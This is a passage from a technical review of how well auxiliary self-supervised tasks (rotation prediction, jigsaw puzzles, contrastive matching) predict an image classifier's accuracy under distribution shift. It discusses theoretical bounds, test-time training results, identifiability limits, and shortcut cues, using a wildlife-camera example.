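- $\mathcal{L}^{\mu}_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss of a particular classifier, which compares a picture's features with the average features of each of the $K$ classes.
- $\ln(M/K)$ corrects for the different numbers of candidates in the two tasks.
- $O(M^{-1/2})$ is an error from using a random sample of wrong candidates, and it shrinks as $M$ grows.

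Read together, the two inequalities mean that anyone who knows the contrastive loss also knows the classification loss, up to a small error.

The argument relies on cropping. Pictures of two elk may look different, but random crops that show only the antlers can be nearly identical. Contrastive training gives each crop the same features as the picture it came from, so the two pictures end up with similar features. If a chain of such overlaps connects every pair of elk pictures, they all end up with the same features. Matching a crop to its original picture is then almost the same as matching it to the average features of all elk pictures.

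This argument needs three assumptions: both altered copies of a picture have the same label, overlapping crops connect all the pictures in each class, and the encoder gives all copies of a picture exactly the same features.

Even when these conditions hold, the bound is loose for realistic batches. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, an extended version of the same work, gives an upper limit of $e/\sqrt{M}$ on the sampling error, where $M$ is the number of wrong candidates. A batch of 128 pictures has 254 wrong candidates, so the error can be up to 0.17 in either direction. With ten classes and features of length 1, the loss of the class-average classifier is about 1.38 if the classes are perfectly separated and 2.30 if the features contain no information about class. The bound therefore leaves an interval 0.34 wide, compared with a range of 0.93 between those two extremes.

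The extended version also allows a share $\alpha$ of copy pairs to have different labels, which widens the interval by $4\sqrt{\alpha}$ on each side. If cropping changes the label in 1% of pairs, for example by cutting out the animal, the interval's width grows to 1.14, which is more than the whole range from perfect to useless accuracy.

Peng and colleagues state that the bound holds "in any unseen test data distribution", but the theorem contains only one distribution. An encoder that minimises the contrastive loss on the old cameras' pictures will generally not minimise it on pictures from a new valley. Their encoder doesn't minimise it on the old pictures either, because it is also trained on a classification loss, and the contrastive loss has a weight of only 0.001 in their main result.

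Their classifier also differs from the one in the theorem. Wang and colleagues use the same features for both losses, while Peng and colleagues put a separate head on the encoder for each task. The theorem's classifier uses class averages from the test distribution, and calculating them at a new site would require labels. The warden's classification head keeps the weights it learned from the old cameras, so its loss could be well above the bound even if the class-average classifier did well.

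Wang and colleagues prove a second theorem that applies to any encoder, and this one is closer to what Peng and colleagues need. It adds terms for the variance within classes, which is the average squared distance between a picture's features and its class average. In the extended version, the upper bound is

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mu}_{\text{CE}}(f) + \ln\frac{M}{K} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}(f) + 2\sqrt{\text{Var}(f(x) \mid y)} + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

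A shift can increase this variance. If fog scattered the features of each class and raised the variance from 0.05 to 0.20, the variance term would rise from 0.45 to 0.89, and 0.89 is almost the whole range of the loss. The variance may stay small under a mild shift, but measuring it requires labels.

Wang and colleagues also give an example in which the contrastive loss does not predict classification accuracy. Suppose an encoder gives all copies of a picture the same features but scatters the features of different pictures at random, regardless of class. The contrastive loss is then as low as possible, but with enough pictures the classification accuracy is close to chance.

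*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Alvandi and Rezaei, 2025) extends an older contrastive bound to shifted data by adding a term that grows at most in proportion to how far each class's average features move. The printed formula subtracts this term, which would improve the guarantee as the shift grows, but the paper's discussion treats it as a penalty, so the sign is presumably a mistake. The bound uses the contrastive loss on the training distribution, however, while Peng and colleagues measure it on the shifted test set. The theory therefore gives a reason to try contrastive accuracy, but the evidence for the fitted line comes from the measured correlations.

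### Improving one task to see whether the other follows

Interventions are better evidence for a causal link than correlations across test sets. If both tasks depend on the same features, improving those features for rotation prediction should also improve classification. The accuracies below come from Sun and colleagues. The corrupted column shows the average accuracy over the 15 kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity.

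| Training | CIFAR-10 (%) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 91.1 | 65.4 | 82.6 |
| Joint training | 91.9 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Test-time training | 92.1 | 69.0 | 84.1 |
| Online test-time training | 91.8 | 79.6 | – |

Both test-time versions start from the jointly trained model and use no further labels. They update the encoder only through the rotation loss and leave the classification head unchanged. The standard version improved accuracy on all 15 types of image corruption. The online version did much better because it could learn from thousands of images with the same corruption.

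The gain on CIFAR-10.1 is much smaller, at 16 more correct pictures out of 2,000. This recovers less than a tenth of the accuracy that the jointly trained network lost between the two test sets. Rotation training helped far more with noise and blur than with whatever makes new photographs harder to classify. In a test on video frames, it did not improve accuracy on aeroplanes, for which the rotation task was often trivial or impossible.

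The amount of sharing matters too. In early experiments, the gains shrank when Sun and colleagues kept some of the shared layers fixed during test-time training. Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, used masked reconstruction as the auxiliary task and also saw poor results when they first tuned the whole encoder for classification. They explain that the encoder specialised in classification, then lost those features when the test-time updates pushed it towards reconstruction.

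Results were better with an encoder that other researchers had already trained on reconstruction and that stayed frozen while the classification head was trained. Updating this encoder on each test image raised average accuracy on severely corrupted ImageNet images from 32.1% to 43.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons and origami of ImageNet classes, rose from 31.3% to 38.9%. In one example, 500 steps reduced the reconstruction loss only from 0.63 to 0.58, while the classification loss fell from 4.81 to 2.36. A small change in an auxiliary score can therefore accompany a large change in classification, which makes it difficult to convert one into the other.

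Boonlia, Dam and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning for Out-of-Distribution Task via Auxiliary Classifier*, reasoned that if high rotation accuracy goes with high classification accuracy, then training a network to predict rotation better should also make it better at classifying shifted data. They added a third head, which also predicts the class, and alternated between two updates. One minimises the sum of the classification and rotation losses. The other changes the encoder and the third head to minimise the main head's classification loss minus the third head's. They intended this subtraction to cancel the classification head's influence on the encoder, so that the encoder would learn mainly from the rotation task.

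| Training | USPS (%) | SVHN (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 60.85 | 22.25 | 83.30 |
| With rotation head | 64.82 | 19.74 | 85.05 |
| With rotation head and third head | 65.22 | 21.09 | 86.90 |

The third head raised accuracy on all three test sets compared with rotation alone, although the plain classifier was best on SVHN. But Boonlia and colleagues report no rotation accuracies, so it is unclear whether the network became better at rotation. Both losses in the extra update use class labels, which could have improved the classifier on their own. The gain of 0.40 points on USPS is also too small to interpret without repeated runs. A more convincing experiment would vary only the weight on the rotation loss and report both accuracies.

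Even that experiment would compare different networks, and a correlation across test sets for one network needn't carry over. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, show this in a linear network with a shared layer and two fixed heads. The network learns both tasks from noisy labels, with a weight of 1 on the main loss and $\lambda$ on the auxiliary loss. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the weights of the two heads and $\epsilon_0$ is the main error without an auxiliary task, the main error after joint training is approximately

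$$\epsilon_{\text{main}} = \epsilon_0 \left(1 - \rho^2\, \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1+\lambda}\right).$$

The auxiliary task has no effect if $\rho = 0$. At the best weight, about 0.41, it reduces the main error by 17% if $\rho = 1$ and by only 4% if $\rho = 0.5$. The sum $\epsilon_{\text{main}} + \lambda\epsilon_{\text{aux}}$ equals $\epsilon_0(1+\lambda^2)$ whatever the value of $\rho$. For a given weight, a pair of tasks with a lower main error must therefore have a higher auxiliary error. The model has no distribution shift, so it doesn't contradict the results for one network on many test sets. But it does show that sharing features is not enough to make two errors fall together in every comparison.

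### What test-time gains can reveal about damage

Recent theory gives several reasons why test-time training works, and not all of them involve repairing damaged features. *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields* (2025) applies the conditions of Sun and colleagues to networks that predict the forces on atoms. The proof shows that for some inputs the two errors have the same sign and the heads use similar features, so an auxiliary update helps on those inputs, but it gives no guarantee for the rest.

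Gandelsman and colleagues call the gradient explanation "intuitive but shallow", because it doesn't explain why the gradients of a particular task should be aligned. They analyse linear reconstruction, with an unknown rotation of the input space representing the shift. A fixed model is biased towards the training data, while a model fitted to one test picture would be far too noisy. They prove that mixing in some information from the test picture gives a lower average error than using the fixed model alone. This supports the idea of repair, but only for linear models and a simple kind of shift.

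Under severe shift, the updates can also conflict with the main task. *CTA* (2025) proposes aligning the self-supervised encoder with the classifier beforehand to reduce this conflict, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats the method as dependent on the auxiliary task's relevance.

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, argue that test-time training can help even without a shift. They propose that foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many uses, are still too small to represent everything well, so updating one for a single test task lets it devote more of its capacity to the few concepts that matter there. If they are right, an improvement after an auxiliary update doesn't prove that a shift had damaged the features. The small gain on the original CIFAR-10 test set, which isn't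 shifted, is compatible with this. Testing the shared-feature explanation properly would require measuring how much each shift disturbs the features that each head uses, and checking whether the ratio between the two heads stays the same across different kinds of shift.

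## Changes in the data that separate the two accuracies

The two accuracies decouple when a change in the data moves one and the other doesn't change by the amount the fitted line predicts. Some of these changes would cause any label-free estimate to fail. Others are a problem only for a particular auxiliary task, such as rotation, and a different task might work.

### Same pictures, different labels

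A label-free method returns the same estimate for two test sets that contain the same pictures but have different correct labels, as in the extreme case where the names of cats and dogs are swapped. If the classifier's accuracy differs between the two sets, the estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) turned this argument into a theorem in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They call accuracy identifiable when only one value is compatible with the available information. Suppose we know the training distribution and the distribution of the test pictures exactly, and two labelling rules, $Q(y \mid x)$ and $Q'(y \mid x)$, both fit everything we know. For two classes, the proof constructs a classifier that, wherever the rules disagree, picks the class that is less likely under $Q$ than under $Q'$. This classifier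 is less accurate under $Q$ than under $Q'$, and we cannot tell from the unlabelled pictures which accuracy is correct. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is therefore identifiable only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible rule $Q(y \mid x)$. Knowing that rule would also let us build the best possible classifier for the new data, so in general estimating accuracy is as hard as finding that classifier.

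Either covariate shift or label shift is enough to restore identifiability. Under covariate shift, accuracy is an average over labelled examples from the training distribution $P$, with each one weighted by how much more common its picture is at the new site:

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,[\,f(x) = y\,]\right].$$

Reweighting works only if every kind of picture at the new site also occurs in the training distribution. Under label shift, the weight is $Q(y)/P(y)$, the ratio of each class's proportion at the new site to its proportion in training. $Q(y)$ can be worked out from unlabelled pictures if the classes' distributions of pictures are linearly independent, which rules out, for example, two classes that look identical. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves identifiability for a broader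 type of shift, under conditions that include that every training class still occurs in the test data. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves it for joint shifts in the labels and some of the input features.

The warden still has to know which assumption holds. Take an invented classifier that answers "elk" when an animal's outline is large and "wolf" when it is small. At the old cameras, half the animals are elk, 90% of elk look large, and 20% of wolves do. The classifier is right 85% of the time. In the new valley, 76% of the outlines are large, which has two possible explanations:

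| Assumption | Share of elk in the valley (%) | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift: elk and wolves look as they did before | 80 | 88.0 |
| Covariate shift: a large outline is as likely to be an elk as before | 65 | 83.5 |

Both rows have the same unlabelled pictures and therefore the same rotation accuracy, but classification accuracy rises in one and falls in the other.

Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and state that the two assumptions lead to different errors for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. One term in the printed derivation has the wrong sign. With the sign corrected, a classifier that divides two equally common training classes at the midpoint has the same error under both assumptions. The theorem does not depend on the example.

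Leest and colleagues used the music service's data to measure the error in a performance estimate that assumes the wrong kind of change. They estimated a classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, after three changes. In the first, a larger share of users was inactive. In the second, a failed database join set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. The third combined both. Reweighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport, as they use it, pairs each new record with an old one and keeps the old label, which assumes that only the recording changed. The table shows the average error over 30 repetitions.

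| What changed | Assuming no change in score | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was right, but did worse than using no method when that assumption was wrong. When both changes occurred together, the best estimate was the classifier's accuracy from before the shift.

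Guaranteed upper limits on the error have the same problem. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives the standard bound, in which the test error is at most the sum of three terms: the training error, a measure of how differently classifiers can behave on the two sets of inputs, and $\lambda$, the lowest combined training and test error that any single classifier in a chosen family can reach. If cats and dogs are the only classes and their names are swapped, every classifier's two errors add up to 1, so $\lambda = 1$ and the bound is at least 1, which is true of any error rate. In general, nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without test labels. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) obtains a usable bound by assuming that one labelling rule holds everywhere, which sets $\lambda$ to zero.

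No theorem guarantees the fitted line's assumption either, but the line still gives an estimate when reweighting cannot be used. For example, if no training picture was foggy, $P(x)$ is zero for foggy pictures, so there are none to reweight.

Complete swaps are rare, but organisations often redefine classes. Suppose the park decides that a picture showing only a tail now counts as "indiscernible", and this changes the correct label of 6% of the pictures. Classification accuracy can then change by up to 6 points while rotation accuracy stays the same. If the warden knows about the new rule, they can correct for it by relabelling the seed set and fitting the line again.

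If nobody has announced the change, only new labels can reveal it. Deng and colleagues suggested adjusting the estimate with a few labelled images but did not test this. In the driving research, refitting on 50 labelled images did help. With 50 labelled images and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 6.5 points. A sample of that size would expose a swap of cats and dogs, but a 12-point estimation error like the one on USPS would barely stand out, and the 6-point change would not stand out at all.

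### Pictures with no right way up

The rotation task is ambiguous for some pictures. Gidaris and colleagues mention pictures that show only round objects, and Deng and colleagues add aeroplanes. A ball against a plain background looks much the same at all four angles, so even a perfect network can do no better than chance, which is 25%.

Such pictures distort the estimate when their share of the data changes. A few do no harm if the share stays constant, because the fitted line already accounts for them. Suppose the warden's network gets 90% of rotations right on ordinary pictures and 25% on ambiguous ones. If ambiguous pictures go from 5% of the total to 25%, for example because a new camera points straight down at a trail, rotation accuracy falls from 86.8% to 73.8%. The estimate from the warden's line, $\hat{c} = 1.2a - 25$, then falls by 15.6 points, even if the classifier recognises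 animals from above as well as from the side.

Sun and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried test-time training on VID-Robust, a collection of video frames. They took frames from seven classes, shrank them to the size of CIFAR-10 images, and tested their CIFAR-10 network on them. The table shows classification accuracy in percent.

| Class | Classification only | Joint training | Test-time training | Online test-time training |
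|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 67.9 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Bird | 35.8 | 36.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Car | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Dog | 14.7 | 15.5 | 21.6 | 22.4 |
| Cat | 52.0 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Horse | 42.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Ship | 66.7 | 66.7 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Average | 41.4 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.4 |

Updating the encoder on the rotation task raised accuracy by 6.1 points on dogs and 11.1 on ships, but not at all on aeroplanes. Sun and colleagues inspected the aeroplane frames and found that even a person often cannot tell whether a picture of an aeroplane in the sky has been rotated. Most of the frames also had black margins on two sides, which give the network a trivial hint about the rotation. They conclude that the auxiliary task has to be both well defined and non-trivial.

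The class figures are weaker evidence than they look. Cars did not improve either, even though a car has an obvious right way up. The ship percentages equal 6/9 and 7/9, so that class is probably tiny and the gain may come from only a few pictures. The table also contains no rotation accuracies. It shows where rotation training failed to help the classifier, which is related to, but different from, a fitted line failing to predict the classifier's accuracy.

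Empty sky lowers rotation accuracy and would make the accuracy estimate too low, while margins raise it and would make the estimate too high. Black bars at the left and right of a picture move to the top and bottom after a quarter turn but look the same after a half turn. A network could use the bars alone to narrow four angles down to two, and so score 50% on pictures with no other clue.

Most proposed remedies concern training. *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Computer Vision Tasks* (2019) warns that a network trained on full images may find a trivial solution, so it uses rotated crops from different regions of the picture. Cropping would also remove margins at test time, if the synthetic sets are cropped the same way. The *Survey on Self-supervised Representation Learning Using Image Transformations* (2022) describes a method that gives ambiguous pictures less weight in the training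 loss. *Countering Noisy Labels By Learning From Auxiliary Clean Labels* (2019) argues that such pictures cause negligible harm when a network learns both tasks together.

That may well be true of training, but in measurement every ambiguous picture in the test set still counts towards auxiliary accuracy. Leaving out the pictures on which the rotation head has low confidence would be risky, because it also has low confidence on animals in fog, and those pictures ought to lower the estimate.

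### Tissue, cells and views from above

In some fields, most images may have no right way up. The survey *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2021) gives satellite and drone images as an example and warns that rotation training may be ineffective on them.

Medical images differ in whether they have a fixed orientation. *SRE-Conv* (2025) describes a network designed to respond consistently however an image is rotated. The network beat ordinary ones on rotated test images, especially those of tissue, skin, retinas and blood cells, which have no fixed orientation. It failed on a set of organ scans that all face the same anatomical direction, presumably because orientation is useful information there. Rotation prediction is therefore at least well defined for those scans, but a tissue slide may have no orientation to predict.

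The broadest evidence comes from *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains* (Wallace and Hariharan, 2020). They trained networks on rotation, jigsaw and other self-supervised tasks for 16 image collections, then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features. On close-ups of textures and microscope images of human cells, no self-supervised task led to even half the accuracy of a network trained on labels. They think rotation and jigsaw cannot be solved on these images except through accidental cues, because the images have no standard orientation and one patch of texture looks much like another.

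The opposite failure occurred on colon cancer tissue. The rotation network predicted 95% of the test rotations correctly, but a classifier using its features identified tissue types with less than 60% accuracy. A classifier using features from a network with random, untrained weights reached 79%. The rotation network had apparently found some hidden cue to the angle. This failure is more dangerous for accuracy estimation because the high rotation score could lead someone to overestimate the classifier's accuracy.

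Rotation features worked better on satellite images than the survey's warning suggests. Their classification accuracy on aerial views of land use was 58% or 70%, depending on when training stopped, compared with 53% or 57% for jigsaw features. Perhaps shadows show which way up the images are.

None of these networks learned classification and rotation together. Joint training would probably have prevented the collapse on tissue, since the classification loss penalises useless features, but tissue slides would still have no correct orientation. Before fitting a line for such images, it makes sense to check that rotation accuracy is well above 25% on clean images, and then that it falls as the images get worse.

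Contrastive matching is the natural replacement because it does not need an upright direction. Wallace and Hariharan tested a close relative, instance discrimination, in which the network treats every image as its own class. It gave the best features of any self-supervised task on the biological collections, but its loss did not correlate significantly with classification accuracy across collections. A well-defined auxiliary task therefore does not necessarily indicate accuracy. However, the comparison used a different network for each collection, so it does not rule out a good linear fit between loss and accuracy for a single network.

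### Tilted cameras, night pictures and new species

Suppose a strap slips and a camera hangs on its side. Each picture now has an extra quarter turn before the computer rotates it by a known angle, so a network that recognises the true orientation gives the wrong answer. If the network used to get 85% of rotations right, nearly all of those become errors, and only some of the old errors become right by luck. If rotation accuracy fell to 5%, the warden's line would estimate a classification accuracy of −19%.

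Classification accuracy would probably fall too, since *SRE-Conv* shows that an ordinary network's features change dramatically even after a small rotation. But accuracy cannot fall below zero, so a negative estimate at least reveals the problem. If almost all the rotation predictions are off by the same quarter turn, the evaluator can easily fix the problem by turning the images back and running the test again.

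Loss of colour could lower classification accuracy while hardly changing rotation accuracy. Wallace and Hariharan found that the bird pictures a rotation network represented as most similar showed birds in the same pose but with completely different colours. The network had learned posture and ignored plumage. Many wildlife cameras switch to infrared at night and take grey pictures, which still show which way up a fox is but not whether it is a red fox or a grey one. The warden could add grey copies to the synthetic sets and check whether they fall on the same line relating the two accuracies as the blurred and noisy copies. If they don't, night pictures need a separate line.

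A species absent from training can lower the classifier's accuracy without lowering the rotation head's. Suppose bison move into the valley and make up 15% of the pictures. The classifier has no class for them, so it gets every bison wrong and its accuracy falls from 80% to 68%. But bison stand on their feet, as elk do, so the rotation head may do as well on them as on any other animal.

To test how well rotation prediction carries over to new classes, Wallace and Hariharan trained rotation networks on half the classes in each collection and tested them on all the classes. Rotation accuracy on the unseen classes fell least in collections where rotation features were least useful for classification. They explain that a network can find the right way up for a bird or an aircraft without knowing its species or model. For a classifier that has to separate similar species, rotation accuracy would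 likewise give little warning of a new species.

Deng and colleagues propose detecting and rejecting pictures from unseen classes before estimating accuracy. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) built a suitable detector by training a network to distinguish each picture from altered copies of itself as well as from other pictures. They report that it detected unfamiliar pictures better than earlier methods on several benchmarks. Neither study tested a detector together with a fitted line.

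A rough calculation suggests that even an imperfect detector would be useful. Suppose 150 of 1,000 pictures show bison, and the detector rejects 120 of those and 40 pictures of other animals. That leaves 840 pictures, and if the classifier gets 80% of the known species right, its accuracy on them is 77.1%. An estimate of 80% would then be 2.9 points too high, compared with 12 points without the detector. But the estimate would cover only the accepted pictures, and a detector that also rejected every elk in fog would make the valley's pictures seem easier to classify than they are.

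New varieties of a known class cause a milder version of the problem. Garg and colleagues tested this on Living-17, which groups ImageNet categories into broad classes of animals, so a classifier can be trained on some kinds of dog and tested on others. They compared several label-free estimates, none of which used rotation. After standard recalibration of the classifier's probabilities, the estimates' mean absolute errors ranged from 4 to 11 points when the test set contained the same kinds of animal as the training set, and from 11 to 27 points when the kinds were new.

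They also used labelled test sets with the familiar kinds of animal to fit a line to one of these estimates, based on the change in the classifier's average confidence. On the new kinds, the line reduced the error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, which is still large. A line fitted to rotation accuracy might do better or worse, but it would have the same weakness, because the synthetic test sets used to fit it are made from old photographs and contain no new kinds of animal.

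### A different mix of classes

The two accuracies can also separate when every picture is as clear as before and every class is familiar. It is enough for the class proportions to change, if the classes that are easy to recognise are not the ones that are easy to orient. Here is an invented example with two classes:

| Test set | Classification accuracy (%) | Rotation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
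| Aeroplanes only | 95 | 60 |
| Cats only | 70 | 95 |
| Half aeroplanes, half cats | 82.5 | 77.5 |
| 80% aeroplanes, 20% cats | 90 | 67 |

Going from equal shares to 80% aeroplanes raises classification accuracy by 7.5 points and lowers rotation accuracy by 10.5. A fitted line with a slope of 1 that was exactly right for equal shares would estimate classification accuracy at 72%, 18 points too low.

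In general, let $c_k$ and $a_k$ be the classification and rotation accuracy on class $k$, and let $q_k$ be the share of that class in the test set. Then

$$c = \sum_k q_k c_k, \qquad a = \sum_k q_k a_k.$$

Suppose a line with slope $w_1$ is exactly right when the shares are $p_k$. If the shares change to $q_k$ and nothing else changes, the error of the estimate is

$$\hat{c} - c = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)(w_1 a_k - c_k).$$

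The error is zero for every possible mix only if $w_1 a_k - c_k$ is the same for all classes, which means the classes lie on a line with slope $w_1$. Joint training does not ensure this. Deng and colleagues report the two accuracies only for whole test sets, and their alterations do not change the class proportions, so we cannot tell from their correlations how large this error is in practice. The warden's error could be large because some of the park's species appear only at particular cameras.

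If the mix is all that has changed, the warden doesn't need the rotation head. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) studies how to estimate class proportions from unlabelled data, on the assumption that the pictures within each class look the same as before. In the two-class example, the classifier calls 95% of the aeroplanes "aeroplane", and 30% of the cats. Suppose it says "aeroplane" for 82% of the new pictures. The share of aeroplanes, $q$, then has to satisfy

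$$0.95q + 0.30(1 - q) = 0.82,$$

so $q = 0.8$. Weighting the known class accuracies by the new shares gives $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 70 = 90\%$, which is correct.

The calculation fails if the weather changes along with the mix of classes. Suppose fog lowers classification accuracy to 80% on aeroplanes and 60% on cats, and the classifier now labels 72% of the pictures "aeroplane". The same equation gives a share of 65% aeroplanes and an estimated accuracy of 86%, when the true accuracy is 76%. The rotation line responds to fog but gives wrong estimates when the mix changes, while the reweighted estimate corrects only for the mix. A regression on both rotation accuracy and the shares of predicted classes might handle the combination. Fitting it would require synthetic test sets that vary in class proportions as well as in appearance, which are easy to make by randomly removing labelled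 pictures from chosen classes.

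## Shortcuts, attacks and adaptation that separate the two accuracies

The two accuracies can also diverge because of how the network solves the auxiliary task, or because someone changes the network or the images after the line is fitted.

In self-supervised learning, a shortcut is a cue that helps with the auxiliary task but not with the main one. Many wildlife cameras print the date and temperature in a strip along the bottom of each picture. A rotation head could learn to use that strip to get every angle right, even in thick fog, and the accuracy estimate would be too high. If the next camera prints no strip, the head loses that cue, and the estimate could be too low even though the animals are just as clear. The black margins in Sun and colleagues' video frames are a similar cue.

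### Lens fringes and tile edges

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, found an unexpected shortcut. Their network received two square patches from a photograph and predicted which of the eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They reasoned that the task is much easier for a network that recognises the object. To stop the network from following lines from one patch to the next, they left a gap of about half a patch between the patches and randomly moved each one by up to seven pixels.

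The network instead used colour distortion from the camera lens. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras this makes the green part of the picture slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. The resulting coloured fringes show where in the photograph a patch came from, and a network that can locate both patches can solve the task without recognising what they show. Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when the network treated some patches as similar only because they came from the same place in their photographs.

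To confirm it, they trained another network to predict a patch's coordinates. It was not very accurate overall, but on the best tenth of images its root mean squared error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the colour difference between green and magenta raised the error to 0.321. The comparison with guessing overstates the network's accuracy, because picking the best tenth also picks lucky predictions. The rise to 0.321 is better evidence that the network used the fringes.

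*Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) points out that the fringes vary between lenses. A new camera could therefore change an auxiliary score without making the animals harder to recognise. The synthetic test sets would not reveal this problem, because they are all altered copies of pictures from the old lenses. Rotation probably avoids this shortcut when the network sees whole pictures, since the fringes are roughly symmetrical about the centre and look the same after a quarter turn.

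Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, measured how much several shortcuts matter. They trained a network on nine-tile puzzles with a preset list of permutations, then reused its weights in a network that finds objects in Pascal photographs. Their training included three safeguards: random gaps between tiles, so that edges don't line up; equal average brightness and contrast in every tile; and small shifts between the colour channels, which hide lens fringes. They removed one safeguard at a time:

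| Safeguards | Puzzles solved (%) | Object detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 88 | 52.6 |
| No colour shifts | 89 | 51.1 |
| No equal brightness and contrast | 90 | 43.5 |
| No gaps | 98 | 47.7 |

Each removal made the puzzles easier and the features worse for detecting objects. Using only ten permutations, all very different from one another, had a similar effect. The network solved 97% of puzzles, compared with 71% when there were 1,000 permutations, but the detection score fell from 53.2% to 49.2%.

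These results compare different networks, none of which learned classification and puzzles together, so they are only indirect evidence about a line fitted to the two accuracies of one network. In joint training, the classification loss should keep features for recognising animals in the shared encoder, but the jigsaw head doesn't need those features when tile edges are enough to solve the puzzle. The two heads could then depend on different features, and a shift that damaged only one head's features would change only that head's accuracy.

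There is also evidence that the tasks can share features. Noroozi and Favaro took a network trained on labelled photographs, kept its first four layers fixed and retrained the rest on puzzles. It solved 83% of them, compared with 88% for their network trained entirely on puzzles. So a jigsaw head can do well with features learned for classification, but this doesn't show that it uses them in a joint network. Deng and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 between jigsaw and classification accuracy, but these don't show it either. Blur and noise damage tile edges as well as the animals being classified, so both accuracies could fall together without shared features.

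### Colour in contrastive matching

Contrastive matching also allows a shortcut, because a network can match crops by their colours without recognising what they show. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced SimCLR, the training recipe that Peng and colleagues use, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. They observed that two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours. When they plotted pixel intensities for crops of two photographs, the histograms alone were enough to tell the photographs apart.

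To find out which alterations prevent this, Chen and colleagues trained networks with one or two kinds of alteration and fitted a linear classifier to each network's features. Networks trained with only one kind could match copies almost perfectly but did not learn good features. Combining random crops with colour changes worked best. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) quotes classification accuracies from this experiment of 56.3% for the combination and 18.8% for colour changes alone.

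Stronger colour changes help contrastive learning but can hurt ordinary supervised training. When Chen and colleagues increased the strength of the changes from one eighth to the full setting, accuracy with contrastive features rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a network trained on labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. If both heads of a joint network train on the same altered pictures, using colour changes strong enough to remove the colour shortcut may lower classification accuracy.

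Chen and colleagues also describe a shortcut unrelated to the content of the pictures. When training is spread over several processors, each one typically rescales features using the average and spread of its own share of the batch. Both copies of a picture are on the same processor, so these statistics leak information about which copies belong together. The network can use this information to match copies better without learning better features. They prevented this by calculating the statistics over all processors.

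Even with these precautions, contrastive features may depend heavily on colour. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) found that they depend on it more than features learned from labels do. Contrastive accuracy might therefore fall more than classification accuracy on the warden's grey infrared pictures. The contrastive estimate would then be too low, whereas the rotation estimate would probably be too high.

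Two further studies explain why a good contrastive score doesn't show which features the encoder has learned. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020), Chen, Luo and Li built datasets in which they could control how much information each feature carried. They found that a few bits of easily learned information shared by both copies could weaken or completely prevent the learning of other features. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, for any one feature in its model of the data, an encoder can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss whether it ignores the feature or distinguishes its values.

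A colour shortcut could partly explain why Peng and colleagues' contrastive accuracy stayed close to 100% on corrupted CIFAR-100, where the classifier was wrong more than half the time. A small batch or one with very different pictures could also have made matching easy. Repeating the matching on greyscale copies would test for the shortcut. If contrastive accuracy fell sharply while classification accuracy fell only a little, the head was relying on colour.

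### When training on the test pictures hurts

Sun and colleagues found that test-time training usually improved classification, but it can also reduce accuracy. *TTT++* (Liu, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on two moons, a standard toy problem in which points in a plane form two interlocking crescents. The main task is to tell which moon a point belongs to, and the auxiliary task is to tell which side of a straight line between the moons it lies on. The two answers agree more often when the moons are further apart.

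A small network with a shared encoder and two heads was trained to over 99% accuracy on both tasks. All the points were then moved and rotated together, in 150 set-ups, and the encoder was updated on the auxiliary task. The updates worked well when the shift had caused few classification errors, but their benefit shrank quickly as the errors increased. In one case with a large shift, the updates moved the classification boundary further from its correct position.

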